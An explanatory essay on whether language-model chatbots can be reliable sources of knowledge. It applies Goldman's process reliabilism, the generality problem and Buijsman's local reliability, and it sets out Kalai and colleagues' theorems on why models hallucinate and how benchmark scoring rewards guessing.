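# Can Generative AI Be a Reliable Source of True Beliefs and Knowledge?

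## What does it take for a source to give knowledge?

Generative AI systems produce new text, images or other content from patterns learned in training. One kind, the language model, is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. Many people now ask language models factual questions. Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot, a product built around a language model, when Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa. The reply is 1503. Nadia believes it and asks nothing further.

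Does she now know the date? That depends partly on what knowledge is, a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. It also depends on how often such replies are true and on what people do with them, which researchers can measure. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, the philosophers Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report that one of them asked both Google Search and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for this date in March 2023. Google's highlighted answer was 1503, which is correct, while ChatGPT answered 1802. Models have improved greatly since then, and one wrong date tells us little about accuracy in general. Still, a reader who didn't know when Leonardo lived would have had no reason to doubt ChatGPT's answer.

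### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the code that uses them. Training determines these numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, software breaks text into tokens (words, parts of words, and punctuation marks) and has the model predict the next token in a passage. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's predictions are close to random at first. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual next token, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

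Much of that text is about the world, so a model that predicts it well contains a lot of information about the world. If many passages link the Mona Lisa with 1503, the model is likely to continue a sentence about the painting's date with 1503. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) call this parametric knowledge, meaning information stored in the parameters that a question can draw out. The model has no entry on the Mona Lisa to look up. OpenAI says its models keep no copies of the training text, but it also removes duplicates from that text to lower the risk that a model repeats it, so models can evidently reproduce some passages more or less word for word.

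Pre-training alone produces a program that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on examples and feedback. Anthropic did this with its 2026 model Claude Opus 5, and it engages workers who help improve its models by, among other things, choosing the outputs they prefer. This feedback makes the preferred kind of answer more likely, but people may prefer an answer for reasons other than its truth.

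When Nadia sends her question, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Because the choice is partly random, asking the same question twice can produce different answers, as OpenAI acknowledges.

Many products add web search, in which software fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input before it answers. This helps most with recent events, because the training text stops at some date, which Anthropic gives as May 2026 for Claude Opus 5. Many models also write out their reasoning first, then generate the final answer from text that includes it. Marchal and colleagues credit significant gains in reasoning to this kind of extra computation at answer time. Nadia's "1503" could therefore have come straight from the model's parameters or from a museum's web page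 that the software had just fetched. These two routes can have quite different error rates, and she may not notice which one produced her answer.

### Why a lucky truth is not knowledge

Nadia's belief is true, but it would also have been true if she had drawn 1503 out of a hat, and nobody would then say that she knew the date. A traditional account of knowledge excludes such lucky guesses by requiring a belief to be justified as well as true.

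Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good evidence for it, but he does not know it, because his evidence has nothing to do with what makes the belief true.

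Nadia could be in the same position. The chatbot's search might have found a page about another painting from 1503, and the model might have attached that date to the Mona Lisa by mistake. The answer would still be correct, and if the chatbot had given her accurate answers in the past, she would have a fair reason to accept it, even though the date came from the wrong painting.

Many philosophers explain such cases by saying that knowledge requires a safe belief, one that could not easily have been false given how the person formed it. This sense of "safe" is unrelated to AI safety. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that a person who simply trusts an AI answer lacks a safe belief, even if the system is usually right.

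### Process reliabilism

Gettier's cases leave open what justification is. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposed an account that suits AI rather well because it does not require believers to be able to defend their beliefs. Goldman compared ways of forming beliefs that plainly confer no justification, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, with perception, memory and good reasoning. The bad ones produce errors much of the time, while the good ones mostly produce true beliefs. Goldman concluded that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable way of forming beliefs, a view philosophers call process reliabilism. A process's reliability is the share of true beliefs among all the beliefs it produces.

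Goldman left vague how large the share of true beliefs must be, on the ground that the ordinary notion of justification is vague too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts it above one half, and presumably well above. It need not be 100%, so a justified belief can be false. If Nadia's way of finding dates is right 95 times in 100, she is justified in believing a date it gives her even when that date is one of the five it gets wrong. Justification also comes in degrees. A man who believes he has just seen a mountain goat is better justified if he had a good look from 30 yards than if he caught a glimpse from far off, because glimpses mislead more often.

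A percentage of this kind describes a type of process that can be repeated, such as asking a certain chatbot for dates in art history. Nadia's exchange with the chatbot happened only once, and its result was either true or false, so that exchange alone can't be right 80% of the time. The percentage will depend on which questions one counts.

On Goldman's account, Nadia does not need to know that the process is reliable or how a language model works, but she may not ignore warnings. Goldman imagined a man, Jones, whose parents invent a story that he had amnesia at the age of seven and that his memories of that time are false. Jones has excellent reason to trust his parents, but he goes on believing the memories. They come from a reliable process, yet his belief in them seems unjustified. Goldman therefore also required that the believer have no other reliable process available that would have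 led to dropping the belief. If Nadia remembers that the same chatbot gave her 1802 last week, she ought to suspend judgement. The condition mainly concerns evidence that a person already has. Goldman thought that a belief can sometimes be justified even if a search for new evidence would have changed it, so Nadia's belief is not unjustified merely because she did not consult a second source.

According to Goldman, a belief counts as knowledge only if its whole history is sound, and a good final stage does not make up for a bad earlier one. Nadia may read the answer attentively and draw sensible conclusions from it, and still not know, because something went wrong before the text reached her. Goldman also granted that a justified true belief can fail to be knowledge for the kinds of reasons Gettier's cases illustrate. An assessment of AI answers can therefore start with reliability, but it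 may need to consider other conditions too.

### The person is part of the process

The chain of events behind Nadia's belief runs from the training text, through the generation of the answer, to her reading and accepting it. Goldman counted only events inside the believer's own nervous system as part of the belief-forming process, though "with some hesitation". On that reading, the process consists of Nadia's reading the answer and believing it, and the chatbot is part of her surroundings. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg included more in the process for beliefs that people take from others. On his "extendedness hypothesis", as the *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others* (2012) summarises it, the reliability of a hearer's belief also depends on the mental processes that produced the testimony. Heersmink and colleagues don't settle whether a chatbot gives testimony at all, but they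 reach a similar picture by treating chatbots as tools, like navigation systems or online encyclopedias, that play a part in how people form beliefs.

Whether two people are equally justified can depend on where we draw the boundary of the belief-forming process. Suppose both believe any fluent answer they read, but one uses a strong model and the other a weak one. If the process stops at the nervous system, they use the same process and are equally justified, even though one is wrong far more often. If it also includes the model, they use different processes, one more reliable than the other. This wider boundary is more useful for finding out whether AI gives people true beliefs.

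The user matters as well as the model. Marchal and colleagues, citing Goldman, suggest that an AI system can yield justified outputs without any grasp of truth, provided that it tracks the truth reliably. That may be right, but Goldman's theory is about beliefs, and the belief about the Mona Lisa is Nadia's. She worded the question, read the reply and decided to accept it.

How a person decides which answers to believe can make a large difference to how reliable their beliefs are. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a person who believes every answer has 100 beliefs, 80% of them true. A person who accepts all the correct answers and rejects half of the wrong ones has 90 beliefs, 89% of them true. Rejecting half of the answers at random keeps the share of true beliefs at 80% on average, but leaves the person with about 40 true beliefs instead of 80. If the wrong answers are more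 persuasive, so that a person accepts all 20 of them but only 60 of the correct ones, 75% of that person's beliefs are true, which is lower than the model's accuracy.

Errors can also accumulate along the chain. Goldman conceded in a note that a series of processes, each reliable but imperfect, may be extremely unreliable as a whole. Suppose that a search finds a sound page nine times in ten, the model reports the page correctly nine times in ten, and the user understands the report correctly nine times in ten. If these failures are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the user ends up with a true belief in only about 73% of cases. The later steps have what Goldman called conditional reliability, meaning they mostly give true results when they start from true ones, so a model that accurately summarizes a false page still produces a false summary.

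These rates all vary from user to user. Heersmink and colleagues stress that users bring very different knowledge, skills and attitudes to a chatbot. Ideally, each would trust it as much as it deserves. Someone who remembers that Leonardo died in 1519 will reject 1802 at once. Someone who looks the date up in a museum catalogue may, on Pritchard's view, come to know it, because the belief no longer rests on the chatbot alone.

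### Three things that "AI is reliable" can mean

Goldman did not settle whether a reliable process is one that actually produces mostly truths over the long run or one that would do so in realistic circumstances that may never occur. He could leave this open because people ordinarily assume that the two roughly coincide. With AI, the actual long-run record may differ greatly from the record it would have in those other circumstances, and people who call AI reliable often mean different things.

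Some people who say generative AI can be reliable mean only that nothing rules out high accuracy. A proof would refute this claim if it showed that any system trained by prediction must often be wrong, even when it can search the web and decline to answer. A poor score for one model would not refute it, because a later model might do better. If a model was highly accurate on a test, that would establish the claim, at least for the kind of questions tested.

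The claim that AI systems have already given such a demonstration is stronger. The evidence for it comes from tests in which researchers ask a particular system questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. Interpreting a score requires knowing whether the system could search the web, whether the questions had appeared in its training text, and how the researchers counted replies such as "I don't know". Many tests also leave out the user, so they measure how often the system's answers are true rather than how often users form true beliefs. Both this claim and the more modest one concern *reliability in principle*, which is the reliability that AI use could reach, or has reached, under favourable conditions such as a strong model, a clear question and a careful user.

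*Reliability in actual conditions* is the reliability of AI use with the products, questions and habits that people really have. Calling AI reliable in this sense means claiming that ordinary users form mostly true beliefs, which no test of a model by itself can show. Researchers have to study what people ask in their own words, which product they use, what they believe afterwards, and whether it is true. A comparison group without the chatbot would show whether it made any difference, because Nadia may have had the date right before she asked. Reports of satisfaction can't replace this evidence, because people may be satisfied with a false answer, such as that Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa in 1802.

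Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for another. A model might score 99% on clear exam questions while many of its users form false beliefs because they ask vaguer questions, use a weaker version or misread the reply. People who mostly ask easy questions could form mostly true beliefs with a model that does badly on hard tests. And if a study finds that ordinary users often go wrong, a better product or a different way of asking questions might still have prevented their mistakes.

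## Reliable for which questions?

Measuring the reliability of Nadia's way of finding dates requires deciding which other exchanges to count along with hers. The count could include every question that people ask chatbots, only those about art, or only those about paintings as famous as the Mona Lisa. These choices could give very different figures, and on a reliabilist view Nadia's justification depends on which figure is the right one.

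### One belief, many processes

Philosophers call this the generality problem, and *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) describes it at length. In its example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree close by, and believes there is a maple near the house. The belief is plainly justified. A process reliabilist has to explain this by the reliability of the type of process that produced the belief, but the process in Smith's eyes and brain belongs to endlessly many types. One type is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. Another is identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, which is more reliable. A third is identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case a window pane, and that type is generally unreliable.

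A person who asks a chatbot how a foreign pension is taxed is likewise doing several things at once: asking an AI, asking this particular model, asking it about tax law, and asking it about the tax on foreign pensions. Suppose these types of asking yield true answers 90%, 93%, 80% and 55% of the time, respectively. Without a rule for choosing among the types, process reliabilism is, in Conee and Feldman's words, "radically incomplete", because it has no implications for any particular belief.

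They set three conditions for such a rule. It must be a general principle, so that nobody can pick a type case by case to fit a verdict already reached. It must give plausible results. It must also keep to the spirit of reliabilism, which rules out types such as "belief based on adequate evidence" because they bring in a different theory of justification under another name.

Everyday categories do not meet the conditions because there are too many of them and each is too broad. A quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the yard but not a belief about exactly how many leaves it has. "Asking a chatbot" is broad in the same way. A much narrower type would include only processes that match in every detail that helped cause the belief. These would all lead to the same belief, so if that belief is a necessary truth, a process of that type can never produce a false belief. Someone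 who asked a chatbot for 17 times 23 and believed the answer, 391, would have used a perfectly reliable process even if the model had in effect guessed. Conee and Feldman also rejected letting the speaker's intended type settle the matter, because speakers can be mistaken about how a belief arose. They thought the prospects of a solution "worse than bleak". The topic page at PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, still describes the matter as unsettled.

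### Buijsman's argument for a local range

After choosing the type of process, we still have to decide over which situations to measure its reliability. Conee and Feldman settled for William Alston's proposal that a process is reliable if it would mostly yield truths over a wide range of typical situations. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Stefan Buijsman argues for a much narrower range, using AI systems as the main example.

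The argument starts with a user who believes whatever a system outputs and has almost no other evidence. A computer vision program tells her that a picture she cannot see contains a dog. The program is unreliable over all possible pictures, because most arrangements of pixels are meaningless and such programs usually can't answer "I don't know". They also make mistakes on realistic pictures. In one experiment that Buijsman describes, a program labelled vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but got 97% of all possible poses wrong, and took an overturned school bus for a snowplow. Programs can also fail when the world changes after training. Some that had forecast demand for products well failed when the covid-19 pandemic began and people started buying large amounts of hand gel and face masks.

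Something similar probably holds for language models, since people can ask endless questions about things that do not exist. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked three models for facts about 100 invented subjects, such as a "National Archive of Future Events", and told them to return an empty list for anything unknown. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still produced statements about 22 of the subjects, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout about 91.

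Yet Buijsman thinks people clearly can get justified beliefs from AI systems, because the systems often do very well on the inputs people give them. If justification requires reliability, and the systems are unreliable across all inputs taken together, then what matters must be their reliability on some smaller set. This argument rests on the judgement that people are justified in such cases, so someone who thinks no one is ever justified in simply believing an AI could reject it. But that person would need a reason other than the program's failures with overturned buses, because those failures have little bearing on how well it identifies an upright bus in a photograph.

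An obvious reply is to describe the process more finely. "Believing this program" may be unreliable while "believing this program about upright vehicles" is reliable, which would remove the need to restrict the range. Buijsman answers that most accounts sort processes into types by what happens in the believer, either the evidence she has or the steps her thinking follows. A user who sees only the words "school bus" has the same evidence and thinks in the same way whichever picture the program received, so on these accounts all the cases belong to one type.

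James Beebe's account does allow finer types, because it divides processes by any factor that changes the probability of truth, but it sets no limit on this division. Suppose a person multiplies numbers by adding them. This method usually gives the wrong answer, but it works for 2 × 2, so "adding in order to multiply 2 by 2" becomes a separate type that always produces true beliefs. If the division continues, some types contain only true beliefs and others only false ones. Every true belief then counts as justified, and reliability no longer explains justification.

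Buijsman's answer to the finer descriptions is weaker for chatbots than for the vision program because it relies on the system following the same steps for every input, and many chatbots search the web for only some questions. "Answering after a search" and "answering from the parameters alone" involve different steps, so they could count as separate types even on the strict accounts. But each type still covers both easy and hard questions, and for these Buijsman's restriction is still needed.

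### Which questions are similar?

Buijsman restricts the range in two ways. The first restriction is by content. To assess the belief that a picture shows a hammer, we should look at the cases in which the program outputs "hammer" and those in which it missed a hammer. Accuracy differs a good deal by label, and vision programs do well with teapots, cats and hammers but badly with screens and printers. The second restriction is by input. Only pictures that resemble the actual one and differ from it in plausible ways count, which includes a face with a slightly different nose but not one with a third eye.

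The main example is a set of programs that classified people by gender from photographs. They were right about 99% of the time for white men but, in the worst case, only 65% of the time for another group. These were all normal faces and normal uses, so measuring reliability over typical situations would combine the results for these groups. On Buijsman's proposal, a user can be justified in believing a program's output about a white man's face but not its output about a Black woman's.

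There are two safeguards. First, whoever sets the range must do so without looking at where the system happens to be right, and must keep it reasonably large. This rules out the 2 × 2 trick. Second, the system must not be reliable by accident. Suppose Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, it was yellow, and she now takes every yellow building for a barn. In a district where all the barns and no other buildings happen to be yellow, she will always be right, but only by luck. A program trained mainly on white men's faces, by contrast, is not accurate about them by luck. Buijsman leaves a full account of the difference to later work.

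Similarity between questions is harder to define. One can compare two loan applications by adding up their differences in age, income and so on, after dividing each by how much that variable usually varies. Questions in ordinary language have no such obvious scale. "When did Leonardo paint the Mona Lisa?" is like a question about a lost work by Leonardo in its wording and subject, but like a question about Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in the fame of the painting. Even a question's position within a message can matter. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports tests with several requests for facts in a single prompt. Accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first request to 30.1% for the fifth.

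Fame looks like a promising measure of similarity for factual questions, since famous things appear more often in training text. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) had three models write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, then used software to split the texts into single claims and compare them with Wikipedia. For OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025), Wikipedia supported 74% to 88% of the claims about the most-viewed subjects, depending on the category, and 50% to 63% of those about the least-viewed. Part of this gap comes from the checking method, because Wikipedia covers obscure subjects in less detail and an unsupported claim may still be true. The gap roughly halved when the software could consult more Wikipedia pages.

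How well known a subject is also depends on the language. Braslavski and colleagues compared how often people viewed the English and Chinese pages on the same subjects. The correlation was 0.62 for rivers but only 0.16 for disasters, so a flood that is obscure to English readers may be well known to Chinese readers.

Fame also matters more for some models than for others. Giordano and Razniewski divided subjects into three levels of popularity and measured the share of each model's statements that a collection of reference texts supported. From the least to the most popular level, the share was 76%, 75% and 79% for GPT-5.4, and 51%, 51% and 63% for DeepSeek V3.2. The kind of subject also mattered more for DeepSeek, whose share was 66% for events and 35% for people, while GPT-5.4's stayed between 82% and 92% across ten kinds of subject. A grouping that separates one model's good answers from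 its bad ones may therefore be of little use for another model.

Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Suppose a model is right about 97% of questions on Leonardo and 60% of questions on lost artworks, and someone asks it about a lost Leonardo. If there are too few questions of exactly that kind to measure, the data do not settle which figure to use. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that the problem eases for anyone who makes many predictions. If two statistical methods disagree about many cases, checking the outcomes of those cases will show that at least one method is wrong and can be corrected. A company with records of millions of questions could compare ways of grouping them like this, provided it also found out which answers were true, but Nadia could not, because she has only one question.

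### A moving target

P.D. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, accepts that epistemologists commonly understand reliability as the share of outputs that are true, but thinks it would make no sense to report such a share for chatbots. A figure for ChatGPT implies nothing about Google's Gemini. Each chatbot is also a "moving target", because engineers may retrain or adjust it between conversations. And its output depends on the topic, the wording of the question, and what came earlier in the conversation. Magnus therefore sets the statistics aside and discusses methods a reader might use to judge a single answer.

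Testers can deal with much of this by measuring reliability locally. If accuracy depends on topic and wording, they can report a separate figure for each, and if it depends on the product, they can name the product. Other philosophers have similarly tied reliability to a purpose. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines a person as justified in accepting a system's output for a given task if and only if the system is reliable for that task. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, adopts Alston's phrase "an appropriate range of cases" but does not say what makes a range appropriate.

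Local measurement also helps with a case that Magnus raises. When a chatbot stops giving a terrible answer that people publicly mocked, it may have improved generally, or its developers may have fixed only that one fault. A tester can find out which by asking closely related questions. If the chatbot now dates the Mona Lisa correctly but still misdates five equally famous paintings, its local reliability is as poor as before.

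Change over time is a harder problem, because every measurement describes a model as it was when tested. Giordano and Razniewski compared nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, on 200 subjects. The share of supported statements stayed between 75% and 88%, but the amount the models stated varied widely. GPT-5.2 covered only 13.5% of the reference facts, far fewer than the version before it. A stable average can also hide changes within single topics. Moreover, the study compared separate, named versions, but companies also change models without announcing it, and then a user can't tell whether last month's figure still applies.

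Precise estimates also require many test questions. Fifty topics, three levels of fame and four ways of wording a question make 600 groups. With 100 questions in each group, the tester would need 60,000 questions and would have to ask them all again after every change to the model. Even then, a measured accuracy of 80% in any one group would have a margin of error of about eight points either way.

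How much this matters depends on what the reliability figure is for. On Goldman's account, Nadia can be justified without knowing how reliable her process is, so it is enough that the chatbot was reliable for questions like hers when she asked, even if nobody measured it. Magnus is asking what a reader should do when faced with an answer, and an unmeasured or outdated figure doesn't help that reader. So, contrary to what Magnus suggests, chatbots can have a meaningful local reliability, even though their users have no practical way to look it up.

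### One average, different users

What users can look up is usually an average over many kinds of question. Suppose a model answers 99% of common questions correctly and 59% of obscure ones, and that 10% of all the questions people ask it are obscure. Its average accuracy is then

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 89.1% + 5.9% = 95%.

Now take a user who asks obscure questions half the time, perhaps because she is tracing her family history. If the model does as well on her common and obscure questions as on everyone else's, the accuracy of the answers she gets is

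0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 59% = 49.5% + 29.5% = 79%.

If a user asks obscure questions more often than most and believes every answer, about one in five of her new beliefs is false, while a typical user of the same model gets one wrong answer in twenty. The published accuracy of 95% is correct for the mix of questions used to measure it, but it may not hold for a particular user. Each additional ten percentage points of obscure questions lowers the accuracy of the answers a user gets by four points.

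Her average also does not settle whether a particular belief is justified. The published average is 95%, her own is 79%, and the figure for obscure questions is 59%. For her question about a village priest of the 1740s, Buijsman's proposal uses the last figure, or a narrower one for questions about parish history. If justification requires being right, say, 75% of the time, her belief about the priest falls short, even though both averages are above 75%. Her belief about the date of the French Revolution, which came from the same chatbot that afternoon, easily meets the requirement.

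Testers often choose the mix of questions behind a published score, and that mix may leave out much of what some users ask about. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini generate an encyclopedia of about a million articles. Wikipedia covered only 567 of the subjects in a random sample of 1,000, so a test built from Wikipedia would have missed the rest. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys research on rarely mentioned facts, including specialist expertise, knowledge in languages with little online text, and local history and culture. People who work in these areas or write in these languages may routinely ask about such facts.

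The mix of questions can change which model is better. Suppose a rival model answers 94% of common questions and 84% of obscure ones correctly. If one question in ten is obscure, it averages 93%, two points below the first model. For the family historian, it averages 89%, ten points above the first model. Despite its lower published score, the rival is better for anyone whose questions are obscure more than one time in six.

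## Does the way language models are trained limit their accuracy?

A proof that programs trained to predict text must often give false answers would show that AI's reliability is limited in principle, whichever questions we used to measure it. The best-known result in this direction is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model makes up rather than copies from a source. In their opening example, the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

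They argue that pre-training makes such errors likely, and that later training does not remove them because developers score models in a way that rewards guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature*, adds an experiment on the second claim.

### Producing a true statement and recognising one

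The main theorem is about base models, which have only been through pre-training. Kalai and colleagues divide the plausible texts that a base model might produce into a set V of valid texts, which includes "I don't know", and a set E of errors. They assume that the training text contains no errors, so the errors the theorem predicts can't be copied from false sources.

A model trained only on truths could avoid producing falsehoods by always outputting "I don't know" or by repeating training passages word for word. But it would then do badly at what pre-training rewards, which is assigning each possible text, including texts the model has never seen, roughly the probability with which it occurs.

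Kalai and colleagues relate this job to a simpler yes-or-no task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in real language, and the other half are errors drawn at random. The task is to say which are which. A base model can do this because it gives every text a probability: label a text valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and label it an error otherwise. The theorem then gives a minimum for the share of false texts among those the model generates:

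error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of two arises because errors and valid texts each make up half of the test. If the model wrongly accepts an error as valid, it must generate that error with a probability above 1/|E|, but the error appears in the test with a probability of only 1/(2|E|). If the model wrongly rejects valid texts that make up 30% of real language, those texts make up 15% of the test. A model that matches real language will also generate texts from below the 1/|E| threshold 30% of the time. Nearly all of these must be errors, because there are few valid texts and each one below the threshold has a tiny probability.

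The first correction, |V|/|E|, is small when wrong responses far outnumber valid ones. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the correction is about 0.5%. For true-or-false questions, the correction is so large that the theorem gives no useful bound, and a separate theorem covers them.

The second correction, δ, is the difference between how often the model generates texts to which it assigns a probability above the threshold and how often those texts occur in real language. Pre-training should keep δ small. If the model generated such texts too often, scaling down all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and pre-training adjusts the model to make improvements of that kind. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. This is calibration in predicting text, which differs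 from the more familiar kind, in which 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct.

A base model that has no information about someone's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Each probability is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. With δ at zero, the theorem implies an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.005, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

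Now suppose the model always outputs "I don't know" instead, although the training text always gave a date. It still gets half of the Is-It-Valid test wrong, but δ rises to 1, and the minimum error rate drops below zero. Under the theorem, a model can therefore avoid false birthdays altogether, provided it predicts poorly what people write, and training after the first stage can produce such a model.

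### Facts that appear only once

The misclassification rate depends on the kind of fact. A model can learn to spell because spelling follows regular patterns, but no model can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved that a calibrated base model makes up false statements about patternless facts, like what a woman had for lunch last Tuesday, at a rate close to the share of such facts that occur exactly once in its training text. They assumed that the text was free of errors, that each document contained at most one such fact, and that no unseen fact was much more probable than the others. The 2025 paper extends the result to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know".

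The number of facts seen only once matters because it indicates how many the model has never seen. Suppose that a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and that 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing puts the chance that the next such statement will be about someone new at roughly 200 in 1,000, or 20%. If questions about birthdays follow the same pattern, about a fifth of them concern people about whom the model has no information. The model gives a date anyway, which is almost always wrong. It can still get the birthdays it saw once right. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to this minimum, which would be impossible if it had to get those birthdays wrong too.

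People often quote the result as "if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model gets at least 20% wrong". The exact statement has corrections. If s is the share of training examples about facts seen once and N is the number of examples, then with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

for birthdays. With s at 20%, δ at zero and a million examples, the third term is about 12 percentage points, and the guaranteed error rate is just under 8%. With 100 million examples the guaranteed rate is 18%. For the 1,000 statements above, the correction is larger than the estimate and nothing follows. So the theorem is informative only for very large collections of similar facts, though these are what language models learn from. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely bear out the predicted relationship.

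This helps explain why models do worse on obscure subjects. National capitals and Einstein's birthday appear so often that the theorem predicts no errors about them. A date in an obituary or a decision in town meeting minutes may appear once or never. Collecting more text may not change this much. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows.

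The theorem doesn't explain every hallucination. Most books and articles are mentioned in many places, yet chatbots have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that here the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less dependably than a database. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered 2 or 3. Models process text as tokens, which makes letters hard to count, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Better models can remove errors of this sort, but no model can deduce a birthday that its training text doesn't contain.

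### Why "I don't know" loses points

Developers train base models further, partly to reduce hallucinations, and compare the results on standard tests called benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. Some answer always has at least a small chance of being correct, so under this scoring guessing is always better on average than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give it 3 or 4 points out of 10, fewer than the 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

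This scoring can rank models in the wrong order for someone who wants true beliefs. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks first, but only 21% of the answers it gave were true, compared with 43% of GPT-5-mini's. When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%), which shows that it had scored lower before only because it abstained.

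A February 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues suggests that such scores may discourage developers from reducing hallucinations. They tested a simple safeguard on four models. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones. Accuracy fell from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for xAI's Grok 4. If each wrong answer had lost a point, the safeguard would have raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.21.

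A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject a safeguard that makes answers more trustworthy. The experiment doesn't show how often developers have done so, or how many of today's hallucinations resulted. There are other incentives to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people whose feedback shapes a model often prefer confident, fluent answers.

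### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks and changing how they count errors. A tester chooses a threshold t, such as 75%, and tells the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability q of being correct, its average score is

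q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when q is greater than t, so answering is better than abstaining only above the threshold.

For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version gives it as 2, which is a slip.) An answer with a 60% chance of being correct scores on average

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

and the model does better to abstain. At 90% the average is

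0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6

and it does better to answer. Under the usual scoring, both answers would have beaten "I don't know".

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that some school and university entrance exams have used. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty. The right amount of caution depends on the purpose, since a mistake about a lift's weight limit matters more than a mistake about an acronym. If the penalty is stated, the same model could guess freely in a quiz and hold back when errors are more serious.

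The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 90% confident of answers that are right only 60% of the time will answer anyway, losing an average of 0.6 points each time. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring in each question, all four models abstained more as the penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 or 9 points, each still scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than never answering. With the safeguard, all four scored higher at every penalty, and also with no penalty, when the system picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

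Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold. Their scoring also doesn't account for hedged replies such as "probably around 1503", which might help Nadia more than a bare date or a refusal.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala warned against reading their 2023 theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable, although the paper's title might suggest it. The 2025 paper offers a counterexample: a calculator connected to a database of questions and answers, which answers those questions and well-formed sums and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it would answer too few questions to be a good chatbot, so anyone arguing that hallucination is inevitable has to specify how much a system must be able to answer.

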